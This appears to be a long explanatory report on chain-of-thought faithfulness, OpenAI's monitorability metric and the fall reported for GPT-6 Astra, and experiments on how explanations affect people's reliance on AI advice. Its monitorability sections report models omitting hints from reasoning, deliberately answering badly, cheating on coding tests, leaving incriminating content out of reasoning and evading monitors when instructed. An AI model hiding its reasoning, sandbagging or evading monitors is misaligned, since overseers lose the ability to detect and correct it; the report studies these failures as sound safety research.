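Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test can misclassify an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. Any short text must leave out most of a model's calculation, so a missing hint doesn't prove that what the text includes is wrong.

The researchers first ran the hint test on three small models. In at least 80 percent of the cases where the hint changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention it. They then scored these "unfaithful" texts with two other metrics. For the first, they replaced the whole text with three dots. A text passed if this changed the answer, because that showed the text had mattered. In many settings, more than 20 percent of the texts passed, and in one setting 60 percent did. For the second, they altered the model so that it forgot one step of the reasoning, then checked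 whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the texts they could test contained a step whose loss changed the answer.

These results show that a text can influence an answer without mentioning the hint, so its influence doesn't prove that it gives the operator the right reason. Suppose the branch manager's note leads the lending model to write "her income is unstable", and that sentence leads it to refuse the loan. Deleting the sentence might reverse the decision, so the text would pass the first test, but the operator still wouldn't learn about the note.

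Zaman and Srivastava also let each model write many chains of thought for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. If c of n texts mention it, the chance for k texts drawn from them is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. For hints attributed to a professor, the chance rose to nearly 0.9 with 16 texts for one model but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra texts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the shorter explanations were merely incomplete, but the measure rises quickly whenever the chance for one text is well above zero. The invented model with a rate of 25 percent would reach 99 percent with 16 independent texts, although three out of four texts would still leave out the hint and an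 operator normally reads only one.

Their distinction is sound, and chains of thought aren't worthless just because they leave things out. But some are false, not just incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which reasoning models used a hint in the question while writing that they saw none. Omissions can also be serious. A lender must include every principal reason in a refusal notice, so a notice that left out the branch manager's note would break that rule if the note had decided the case. Developers also can't assume that fixing one kind of failure fixes the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that training a model to do better on one faithfulness metric may not improve its results on another.

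### Reasoning the model needs

A model can use a hint such as "a professor favours C" without writing anything about it, because the hint requires no working out. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, tests whether reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. METR argues that a chain of thought is better understood as scratch paper than as a report. A person multiplying two long numbers, for example, has to write down the intermediate results.

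The researchers used mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are much harder to guess than multiple-choice answers, and kept those that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts. They added a clue to the answer. If the model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that took several steps to solve. To find out which clues required written reasoning, the researchers asked each model to solve each clue by itself without writing any reasoning.

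Among 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning, METR found only three where the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This result relies on a looser definition of faithfulness than the hint test does. In one of METR's illustrations, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". A model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The model invented the source of the sum, but METR counts the text as faithful because it includes every major step. When METR required the text to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

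METR also built a detector, a language model that read the problem, the reasoning and the answer without being told whether there had been a clue. It correctly identified 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 percent of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues that the tested model could use without any written reasoning, so the reasoning can show that a model used a clue even when the model doesn't say so. These results call for caution because METR used an unusual prompt to make models rely on the clues, which may also have made them discuss the clues more. The runs with clues also involved harder problems than the runs without, which may have helped the detector.

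As with the detection scores for labels, a detector with good rates can still raise many false alarms. If only 10 of 1,000 runs used a clue, the detector would probably flag all 10 and about 38 others, so about one flag in five would be correct.

METR's finding is most reassuring to the lender about work that takes several steps, such as comparing a year of bank statements with the income on the application. If the model needs written reasoning to do this, the operator can probably follow what it did. But a model may not need to write anything to favour a male applicant or defer to a branch manager. Its written reasoning could show every step of the income calculation correctly and leave out the influence that decided a close case.

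### What OpenAI's monitorability score counts

Developers can also give up on measuring whether the reasoning is faithful and measure whether it is useful for catching problems. OpenAI does this with a metric called monitorability, which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's actions, such as whether it cheated on a task. The monitor is a second language model that reads some or all of what the first one wrote and did. The score is:

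g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is another name for recall, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor clears. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72. Unlike the hint test, this score penalizes false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would score zero. One that tossed a coin would score 0.25. But the product doesn't show which kind of error the monitor makes more often. A score of 0.54 could mean that it catches 90 percent of cases and clears 60 percent, or the reverse, and the difference would matter a great deal to a hospital or a bank.

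OpenAI averages this score over three kinds of test. In intervention tests, researchers change the model's input, for instance by adding a hint, and see whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. In process tests, they use problems with only a few known solution methods, and the monitor has to find evidence of one of them in the reasoning. In outcome tests, the monitor looks for a property that researchers can check from the result. For example, a model that passes the tests on an impossible coding task must have cheated, and the monitor should find signs of this.

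The intervention tests improve on the simple hint test by running each question many times with and without the hint. In an example by Guan and colleagues, a model picks the hinted answer 25 percent of the time without the hint and 85 percent of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 71 percent. The monitor gets a full score for catching cases if it flags at least 71 percent of the hinted answers. This standard is generous because the model in the example follows the hint 80 percent of the time and guesses otherwise. The hint therefore accounts for 80 of the 85, and a monitor could miss a quarter of those 80 and still get a full score.

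A model's stated reasoning can get a high monitorability score without being faithful. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4, a missing step that any competent monitor can fill in. Faithful reasoning can also get a low score, for instance if it is in French and the monitor reads only English. The score therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model, so two developers who used different monitors couldn't compare their results.

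The monitorability score can also fall for reasons unrelated to the reasoning. During one training run, monitorability appeared to drop on a test of whether a model would deliberately answer badly. The researchers later found that the model had mostly stopped answering badly on purpose, and the monitor was scoring low because it found no intent in ordinary mistakes. OpenAI now leaves out results when too few questions show a clear effect. It has also said it will report monitorability in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, for as long as the property remains important to its safety strategy.

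### The fall reported for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is "less likely to include incriminating information" in its chain of thought. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to.

The overview gives no score for the fall in monitorability. It describes "these findings" as largely the result of adversarial tests, in which researchers push the model to avoid detection. But OpenAI's much longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitorability also fell in the standard tests, where nobody encouraged the model to hide anything. Someone who reads only the overview could easily conclude that the problem is limited to adversarial tests.

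The system card plots scores for three monitors. The one that saw the chain of thought but not the model's actions generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, and the one that saw everything also did worse. The third, which saw the actions and final answers but no reasoning, did better on Astra, though OpenAI attributes some of this to the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

Most of the fall came from Astra more often writing little or no reasoning. On several tests, the difference between the models largely disappeared when OpenAI compared texts of similar length. The difference remained on a test in which a patient's own guess at the diagnosis appears among the symptoms. The guess influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to support the diagnosis independently. Astra's final answers on this test cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. The answer was therefore sometimes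 a better guide than the reasoning, so a hospital using Astra would have to check both. Young found the opposite pattern in open-weight models.

Astra can also do far more than earlier models when it writes no reasoning. This makes METR's results less reassuring, because they apply only to tasks that a model can't do without written reasoning. Fewer tasks will meet that condition as models improve, and METR's 21,272 runs used models from 2025 or earlier.

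A model with a lower monitorability score doesn't necessarily behave worse, and OpenAI says that Astra behaves better than Sol. When OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 serious problems for Astra and 73 for Sol. But the monitor may have missed some problems, and monitors with full access generally do worse on Astra. Missed problems could explain the whole difference only if the monitor's detection rate for Astra were less than half its rate for Sol. Such a large drop seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the difference.

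Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organization AI Futures Project, responded to the release by urging OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide monitorability standard, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). If the standard required every company to use the same tests and monitor, buyers could compare models from different companies, which they can't do with OpenAI's figures alone.

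### Publishing the score or the reasoning

The monitorability score helps a company decide how far to rely on automatic checks of a model's reasoning. After reading the system card, a lender that planned to catch bad decisions by scanning Sol's reasoning should trust that plan less with Astra. The loan officer can't use the score to decide whether a particular refusal is sound.

The reasoning can help her with that. She can compare the facts it gives with what she knows, as she could with an ordinary notice, and check whether the conclusion follows from them. But she can't treat the absence of a suspicious remark as evidence that nothing improper influenced the model.

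Developers don't always share the full text of a model's reasoning. In late 2025, Guan and colleagues had to exclude Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models from their comparison because the companies gave outside users only summaries of the reasoning. Professional evaluators can also have limited access. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, could read Astra's reasoning on two of three days. It had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison.

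A summary of a model's reasoning is itself an explanation, and it can lose what made the original useful. If one sentence in 2,000 words of reasoning mentions the branch manager's note, a 100-word summary may well omit it. A monitorability score measured on the full text doesn't show how much an operator can detect from a summary. A developer that publishes both the score and summaries should run the same tests on the summaries and report that score separately.

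Some researchers are trying to judge whether the reasoning in a single text is faithful. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, track a model's internal activity as it writes each token and train a classifier to recognize where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. A judgment about a single text is closer to what an operator needs than an average, but this method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service rarely have.

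If the loan officer suspects the branch manager's note is influencing the model, a simpler test is to run the model ten times with the note in the file and ten times without it. If the model refuses the applicant nine times with the note and twice without, the note is affecting this decision, even if none of the 20 reasoning texts mentions it.

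## Experiments that give people an explanation or a probability

A loan officer who has read a model's reasoning still has to decide whether to accept its answer. Researchers study this decision by giving people tasks with known answers and help from a model that is sometimes wrong. Some people see only the model's answer, others also see an explanation or a probability, and the researchers compare how well each group does.

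Accuracy, the share of tasks people get right, is the usual measure, but it combines two others. Agreement is the share of the model's right outputs that people accept, and error recovery is the share of its wrong outputs that they correct. If the model is right on 60 percent of the tasks, then:

accuracy = 0.6 × agreement + 0.4 × error recovery

A person who accepted everything would have 100 percent agreement, zero error recovery and 60 percent accuracy. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, report three experiments that show why separating the two measures matters.

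### Visual puzzles in three stages

The first two experiments used a kind of puzzle common in intelligence tests. Each puzzle has eight panels of shapes that follow hidden rules, and the solver picks the missing ninth from eight options. In the first experiment, 27 people answered three times, first on their own, then after seeing a model's prediction, and finally after seeing an explanation. Some explanations were short texts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Others were occlusion heatmaps, like those for lung scans, from DCNet, a neural network that specializes in these puzzles.

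People's accuracy was 37.0 percent at first, 49.8 percent after the prediction and 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence in their answers rose only after the explanation, even though it did not improve their accuracy.

The researchers also analyzed 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the model's. When the model was wrong, people gave the right answer 33.7 percent of the time both after seeing the prediction and after seeing the explanation. When the model was right, they gave the right answer 64.8 percent of the time after the prediction and 62.0 percent after the explanation. Explanations showed no sign of being more useful when the model was wrong. However, the experiment was small, and the researchers hadn't calculated beforehand how many people they would need to detect an effect, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

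People's confidence in their first answer made a much larger difference. Those with the lowest confidence switched to the model's answer 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.9 percent for those with the highest.

### Written explanations against probabilities

The second experiment had 100 people in groups of 20. One group saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw a written explanation, a heatmap, or a probability for each of the eight options. Everyone who had help from a model saw six right predictions and four wrong ones.

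Error recovery was 16.2 percent with written explanations and 37.5 percent with probabilities. Since 20 people each saw four wrong predictions, these rates represent 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. The difference would change accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, because only four predictions in ten were wrong. If the people given probabilities had also accepted correct predictions 14 percentage points less often, the two groups would have been equally accurate. With a model that was right 95 percent of the time, the same difference in recovery would change accuracy by about one point, and a report that gave only accuracy would make the two formats look almost equally good.

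Probabilities could help because a person who rejects an answer needs another one. DCNet gives each option a raw score z, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

probability of option i = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₈)]

If the raw scores are 3 for option A, 2 for option B and 0 for the other six, the probabilities are about 60 percent for A, 22 percent for B and 3 percent for each of the rest. Someone who doubts A can see from these probabilities that B is the next candidate, which she couldn't learn from a text that only argues for A.

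The actual chance that A is right may differ from the 60 percent. A model's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, it is right in 60 percent of the cases where it gives a probability of 60 percent. Cohen and colleagues did not calibrate DCNet's probabilities, but they found that the probabilities matched its accuracy fairly closely on these puzzles.

There are two good reasons not to conclude that probabilities work better than explanations. The difference in recovery across the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). More seriously, the groups saw predictions from different models. Claude supplied all ten in the written-explanation group, DCNet supplied all ten in the probability group, and each supplied five in the group with predictions alone. The researchers chose each group's puzzles separately so that every group would see four errors,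 but this did not control for how hard the errors were to spot. Claude's wrong answers may have been more tempting than DCNet's, or the puzzles shown with them may have been harder to solve.

The paper is not entirely consistent about how much the result shows. Its abstract, which is the more reliable summary, says no format did significantly better than the prediction alone, while its discussion says written explanations underperformed probabilities on the puzzles.

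Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate a rule based on the probabilities would have been. The rule, called "selective automation", takes the model's answer whenever its top probability is more than 10 percentage points above the next one, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. In the example above, the gap is 38 points, so the rule would choose A whatever the person thought. The rule was more accurate than any group of people. But the researchers applied it afterwards to answers from the 20 people who had seen probabilities, so nobody worked under it. People might try less hard if they knew software would often overrule them. The rule also accepts every error the model makes with a clear lead, and in lending those may be the errors an operator is there to catch.

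### Law-school logic questions

The third experiment had a very different result. Its 80 participants, again in groups of 20, answered ten logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 supplied the predictions, and six of the ten were right.

| What people saw with the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% |
| A probability for each choice | 47.0% |
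| An explanation by a human expert | 55.5% |
| An explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 72.5% |

The differences between ChatGPT-5's explanations and the other formats were large and statistically significant. Only the people who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations beat the 60 percent accuracy they could have got by accepting every prediction. Under-reliance was part of the problem in the group that saw only the predictions. Its accuracy was 48.5 percent, which means that people accepted at most 81 percent of the right predictions, even if they corrected none of the wrong ones.

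Error recovery with ChatGPT-5's explanations was 47.5 percent, so agreement was about 89 percent by the formula above. The same accuracy of 72.5 percent could have come from accepting every right prediction and recovering from 31 percent of the errors, or from accepting 80 percent of the right predictions and recovering from 61 percent of the errors. Depending on which mistakes the model makes, a bank worried about refusing good customers might prefer a different combination from a bank worried about bad loans.

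Even in the best group, people failed to correct more than half of the model's errors. The 47.5 percent can't be compared directly with the recovery rates on the puzzles. A person who rejected every wrong prediction and guessed among the remaining options would recover from 33 percent of errors on a question with four choices, but only 14 percent on a puzzle with eight. The statistical evidence on recovery is also less clear than the evidence on accuracy, because the paper reports the same test result for both, which may be a mistake.

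Probabilities did badly here because they carried little information. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to state its confidence in each choice, it often gave its preferred answer a very high probability whether it was right or wrong. Before showing probabilities to its loan officers, a lender would have to check that the probabilities differ between the model's right and wrong decisions.

Cohen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the format of the task. A reader has to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes and positions while holding the puzzle in mind. A logic question is already in words, so the explanation can go through the argument step by step. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT-5's texts did so much better than the experts', which were also in words.

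The content of the texts may be part of the reason. ChatGPT-5 was prompted to write a sentence or two about how each choice related to the argument, so its text could contain the information a reader needed to find the right answer even when the model picked a wrong one. The expert explanations came from an earlier experiment, for which a researcher had written an argument supporting each wrong choice, and a good argument for a wrong choice is unlikely to help a reader find the error.

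### More acceptance of right and wrong answers

That earlier experiment is the best-known evidence that explanations don't help people tell right outputs from wrong ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noted that many studies had found people made better decisions when they were shown a model's explanations, but that the model in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In a study of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, the model 87.0 percent, and people with the model's help 74.6 percent. With such a large gap, anything that makes people accept more of the model's answers raises their accuracy, even if they accept them blindly.

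Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the model was about as accurate as people. Participants either judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with a model that was 84 percent accurate, or answered 20 LSAT questions, with a model that was 65 percent accurate. Each condition had about 100 participants. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that most influenced the prediction, as identified by LIME or a person. For the LSAT questions, they were short written arguments.

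Adding explanations made no significant difference to people's accuracy on any of the three tasks. This was a demanding test, because the people who saw no explanations still saw the model's prediction and confidence. On the beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time unassisted, 89 percent with the model's prediction and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw highlights from LIME. The 89 percent was better than either people or the model achieved alone.

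The researchers found a reason when they separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer helped people when that answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. These effects can easily cancel out. The model was right on 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong on eight. If an explanation raised acceptance by 2 percentage points on the 42 and by 10 points on the eight, a person would on average gain 0.84 correct answers and lose 0.8. Her accuracy would hardly change, but she would accept noticeably more of the model's errors.

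The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a book review, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by 5 percent compared with showing confidence alone. Unassisted people got most of these reviews right, and participants learned after each review whether they had been correct. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who had seen the model make obvious mistakes became harder to convince.

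The researchers also tried to make explanations less one-sided with an "adaptive" version, which explained the runner-up as well as the chosen answer when the model's confidence was low. People agreed less often with the model's low-confidence answers, as intended, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. People who doubt an answer still need to be able to solve the problem themselves, and the adaptive version gave no warning about errors the model made with high confidence.

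Explanations from language models are more fluent than highlighted words, so they might be more persuasive. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Each person predicted either whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw predictions by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Some also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

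The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Reliance, the share of predictions people followed, was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with predictions alone. It was lower with extremely persuasive explanations than with neutral ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

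In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only predictions were better at telling which were right. This agrees with Bansal and colleagues' results for beer reviews and LSAT questions, though it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

### The cost of checking

These results may mean that people take an explanation as a sign of competence and trust a model more just because it has given a reason. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose instead that people decide, often without thinking about it, whether checking the model is worth the effort. On this view, many people accept the model's answer to an LSAT question without checking it because reading the explanation takes about as much work as answering the question.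 They should catch more errors if an explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task.

Bansal and colleagues' own data give this some support. Only 2 percent of their LSAT participants reported using the explanations to check the model's answers, and the researchers suggest this was because checking took more effort on the LSAT questions than on the reviews.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes because they could change the difficulty of the task and of the explanation separately. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the one reachable from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. The main explanation was a coloured line showing the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, its line went through a wall, so a person could find the error by following the line instead of solving the maze.

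In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares, with or without the line. The line made no clear difference to over-reliance on the small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes it reduced over-reliance and, in an unplanned analysis, also raised accuracy. The line was the same kind of explanation each time, but it saved far more work on mazes that were hard to solve by eye.

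The second experiment made the explanation harder to use. Instead of a line, people got the route in words, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace it themselves. The information was the same, but over-reliance was higher than with the line on both medium and large mazes, and no different from that with the prediction alone. If the mere presence of an explanation raised trust, over-reliance should have been higher with the written directions than with the prediction alone.

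Next, the researchers made errors as obvious as they could by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was very small and the experiment exploratory, so zero isn't a reliable estimate. Still, the result suggests that over-reliance can fall a lot when an error is obvious.

If the account is right, people should also check more when a right answer is worth more to them. In another experiment, 114 people earned a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they solved correctly, and over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus. This may be because checking earns more when the bonus is larger. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a check always finds and corrects the error, checking earns an average of 10 cents a maze with the larger bonus and a fifth of a cent with the smaller one. For a loan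 officer, the equivalent of the bonus might be how much her employer cares about wrong refusals compared with the number of files she clears.

These experiments show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but under conditions that many real explanations don't meet. If the line showing the suggested route went through a wall, people could see that the route was impossible. A reader can't tell whether a refusal was right from a feature attribution that gives missed payments a score of 0.45. The AI was also simulated, so the line had no internal process to represent. It helped because people could check it against the maze, just as doctors could check an annotation on a head scan by looking for blood, which makes it closer to a justification than to an explanation.

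The effort of checking also explains only part of what Cohen and colleagues found. Their written explanations of visual puzzles resemble the written directions for the mazes, since readers of both have to match words to a picture. The results for the law-school questions are harder to explain this way. Expert explanations helped Bansal's participants little and Cohen's not much more, while ChatGPT-5's explanations of the same kind of question helped a great deal. Both kinds of explanation were short, so reading effort seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The information they give about the other answer choices probably matters too.

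Another risk with this account is that, after any experiment in which explanations fail, someone can say that checking must have taken too much effort. To test the idea fairly, researchers have to measure that effort separately. Vasconcelos and colleagues made a start in their last experiment, which measured how much money 76 people thought different explanations were worth. People valued explanations more when the task was harder and when the explanation was easier to understand.

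### Could the explanation have exposed the error?

An explanation can help people find an error only if it looks different when the model is wrong, and many explanations don't. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people completed an experiment in which they decided which university students were at risk of dropping out. A simulated AI gave advice on 15 students and was wrong about four. For half of the participants, it also listed the three facts about the student that best supported its prediction. Even if it wrongly predicted that a student would drop out, the list would contain the three facts that pointed most strongly to dropping out. The explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance, as one would expect from a list that leaves out the opposing evidence.

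The experiment also tested a popular remedy for over-reliance, which is to have people decide for themselves before they see the AI's advice. Some earlier research had found that this reduced over-reliance. In this experiment, it increased over-reliance with or without explanations, and the odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high. The task was hypothetical and the answers had no consequences, so professionals might behave differently. But asking loan officers for a first opinion may not protect them from the model's errors.

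Participants' stated trust in the AI only weakly predicted how often they followed it. The correlation was 0.25, so differences in stated trust accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in behaviour. Participants who were given explanations reported more trust than those who weren't if they made their own decision before seeing the advice, but slightly less if they saw the advice immediately. A developer who tested an explanation with a trust questionnaire could therefore get opposite results depending on when people saw the advice.

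Explanations failed more surprisingly in an experiment where they were supposed to reveal errors. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues had 218 people rate six job applicants from 0 to 100 (*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, published in 2026 with data from 2022). Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. Three of the scores were accurate, and three were 40 percent too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the score.

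For the inaccurate scores, the researchers lowered the bars too. One applicant was fluent in English and had an above-average final grade, but the chart showed negative bars for both. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could see that something was wrong, yet people with charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people without them. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. They also raised people's average rating of their own understanding of the algorithm from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5.

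The charts and the maze lines both contained evidence of the error, so evidence alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps a line that crosses a wall is obviously wrong, whereas someone who sees a negative bar for a good grade may assume that the algorithm has a stricter standard. Comparing five bars with a CV might also take about as much effort as judging the applicant directly, which would fit the effort-based account, but Hunsicker and colleagues didn't measure effort. The bars may also have lowered people's own opinion of a qualification before they went back to the CV.

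The reasons a loan officer reads may be facts or judgments. She can check "two missed payments in March" against the account. With "unstable income", she has to decide how much variation is too much, having already seen the model's answer.

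## What the human studies show when combined

Experiments on explanations often contradict one another. For example, ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people answer law-school questions, but people shown bar charts stayed closer to an algorithm's wrong ratings of job applicants. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one average, giving more weight to more precise ones. It can show whether explanations usually help and by how much, but the average may hide conditions in which they help a lot or do harm.

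### A common scale for different tasks

One extra percentage point of accuracy may be a large gain on one task and a trivial gain on another. Researchers therefore convert each result to a standardized mean difference (SMD), which compares the gap between two groups with the usual spread of scores inside a group:

SMD = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation

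The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average. Suppose loan officers who see explanations judge 71 percent of applications correctly on average, those who don't see them judge 70 percent correctly, and the standard deviation is 10 points. The SMD is then 0.1. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a random officer who sees explanations will outscore a random officer who doesn't about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference between the groups.

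An SMD doesn't measure practical importance, and it depends partly on the length of the test. If the officers are equally skilled and their scores differ only by luck, the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points when each judges 20 applications, but about 5 when each judges 80. The same gain of one percentage point would give an SMD of 0.1 in the short test and 0.2 in the long one.

### What explanations add to AI advice

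Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. Each experiment recorded whether people's decisions were right or wrong, and had a control group that saw either no advice or AI advice without an explanation. Haag left out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because practice in one could affect their results in the next. This excludes studies like the brain scan trial, whose participants read the same scans with and without annotations.

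People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no advice, by an SMD of 0.52 (95 percent interval 0.28 to 0.76). They also did better than people who had AI advice alone, but only by 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation is 10 points, as in the loan example, these are gains of about five percentage points and one percentage point, respectively. The two averages come from different sets of experiments, so the difference between them is only a rough estimate of the effect of the advice itself, but the advice clearly accounts for most of the benefit. Schemmer and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis of nine articles also found only a small effect from adding explanations, and it was not statistically significant.

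In the comparison with AI advice alone, sampling error explained only about half of the variation between results. Most of the rest came from five unusual results, and removing them left the average almost unchanged at 0.10. Among the experiments that Haag included, Bauer and colleagues found that explanations sometimes made people rely too much on wrong predictions about borrowers, while Buçinca and colleagues found that showing similar examples helped people spot wrong predictions about the fat content of meals.

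The small average gain may also be an overestimate. Haag used a standard checklist to rate each experiment's risk of bias, the chance that its methods distorted the result. Common problems included failing to describe how people were assigned to groups and dropping participants after assigning them. In the comparison with AI advice alone, the SMD was 0.05 (not statistically significant) in experiments with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Leaving out the high-risk experiments reduced the overall average to 0.07, which was no longer significant.

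Only four of the 33 experiments had a high risk of bias, and they may have differed from the others in their tasks as well as their methods. When the control group had no advice, weaker methods did not go with larger effects. The SMD was 0.62 in low-risk experiments and 0.37 in those with some concerns, although the difference could be chance. The "low risk" label is also slightly generous, because Haag applied it to experiments whose only fault was the lack of a published plan.

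Even so, the low-risk experiments are the best guide to what explanations add. Their interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14, which with a standard deviation of 10 points is between a loss of 0.4 percentage points and a gain of 1.4. Some explanations may help much more in the right conditions, but a lender shouldn't expect a large improvement just from adding explanations to a model's advice.

### Results by type of explanation

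Haag compared three types of explanation, again with AI advice alone as the control.

| Type | What it gives the reader | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The influence of each part of the input | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | Similar cases from the data | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | A change to the input that would change the output | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

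Only feature attributions had a statistically significant effect, but this doesn't show that they work best. Chance could easily have produced the differences between the types (p = 0.49), and the intervals for the other two are wide enough to include a larger benefit. The counterfactual group was also mixed, since it included explanations listing changes that would not affect the output.

None of the three types is prose written by a language model, so the averages provide little evidence about the explanations chatbot users now see most often.

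Haag suggests that an explanation's fit with the task matters more than its type. This view, known as cognitive fit theory, holds that people do worse when they must convert information into another form before using it. Cohen and colleagues gave a similar reason why written explanations failed on visual puzzles. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the meta-analysis didn't measure fit, so it can't show that fit explains the variation.

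### Why task performance is not enough

Haag's averages, like the accuracy figures in single experiments, don't separate how often people accept right outputs from how often they correct wrong ones. In the invented example below, a model is right on 80 of 100 loan applications, and a lender tests two explanations with its officers.

| What the officers see | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs corrected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
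|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 68 | 8 | 76 |
| Advice with explanation A | 72 | 5 | 77 |
| Advice with explanation B | 68 | 9 | 77 |

Both explanations raise accuracy by one percentage point, which is about the size of Haag's average gain if the standard deviation is 10 points. But with explanation A, the officers miss 15 of the model's 20 errors instead of 12, so explanation A would lower their accuracy if the model got much worse. If the model were only 70 percent accurate and the rates of acceptance and correction stayed the same, officers using explanation A would make 70.5 correct decisions per hundred, compared with 71.5 for those with advice alone.

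Haag acknowledges that accuracy doesn't measure how well people's trust matches the quality of the advice. Haag also lacked the data to test whether the model's accuracy changed the effect of explanations. Some control groups saw a confidence score along with the AI's advice, and the score could have helped them decide when to doubt the advice. A small gain over these groups therefore doesn't mean that the explanation was useless.

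### Explainability and trust across 90 studies

Explanations appear to be more strongly linked with trust than with performance. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (0.194 in the paper's text). The abstract calls this correlation "moderate", but the results section correctly describes it as weak, since the paper's own scale classes 0.1 to 0.3 as weak. Differences in explainability account for about 4 percent of the variation in trust.

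A correlation of 0.196 would correspond to an SMD of about 0.4 if it came from two groups of equal size, one with explanations and one without. That is more than four times the gain in performance from adding explanations to AI advice. The comparison is rough, because the two meta-analyses cover different studies and many of the 90 may not have compared such groups. But if explanations do raise trust this much more than they improve decisions, some of the extra trust is probably undeserved.

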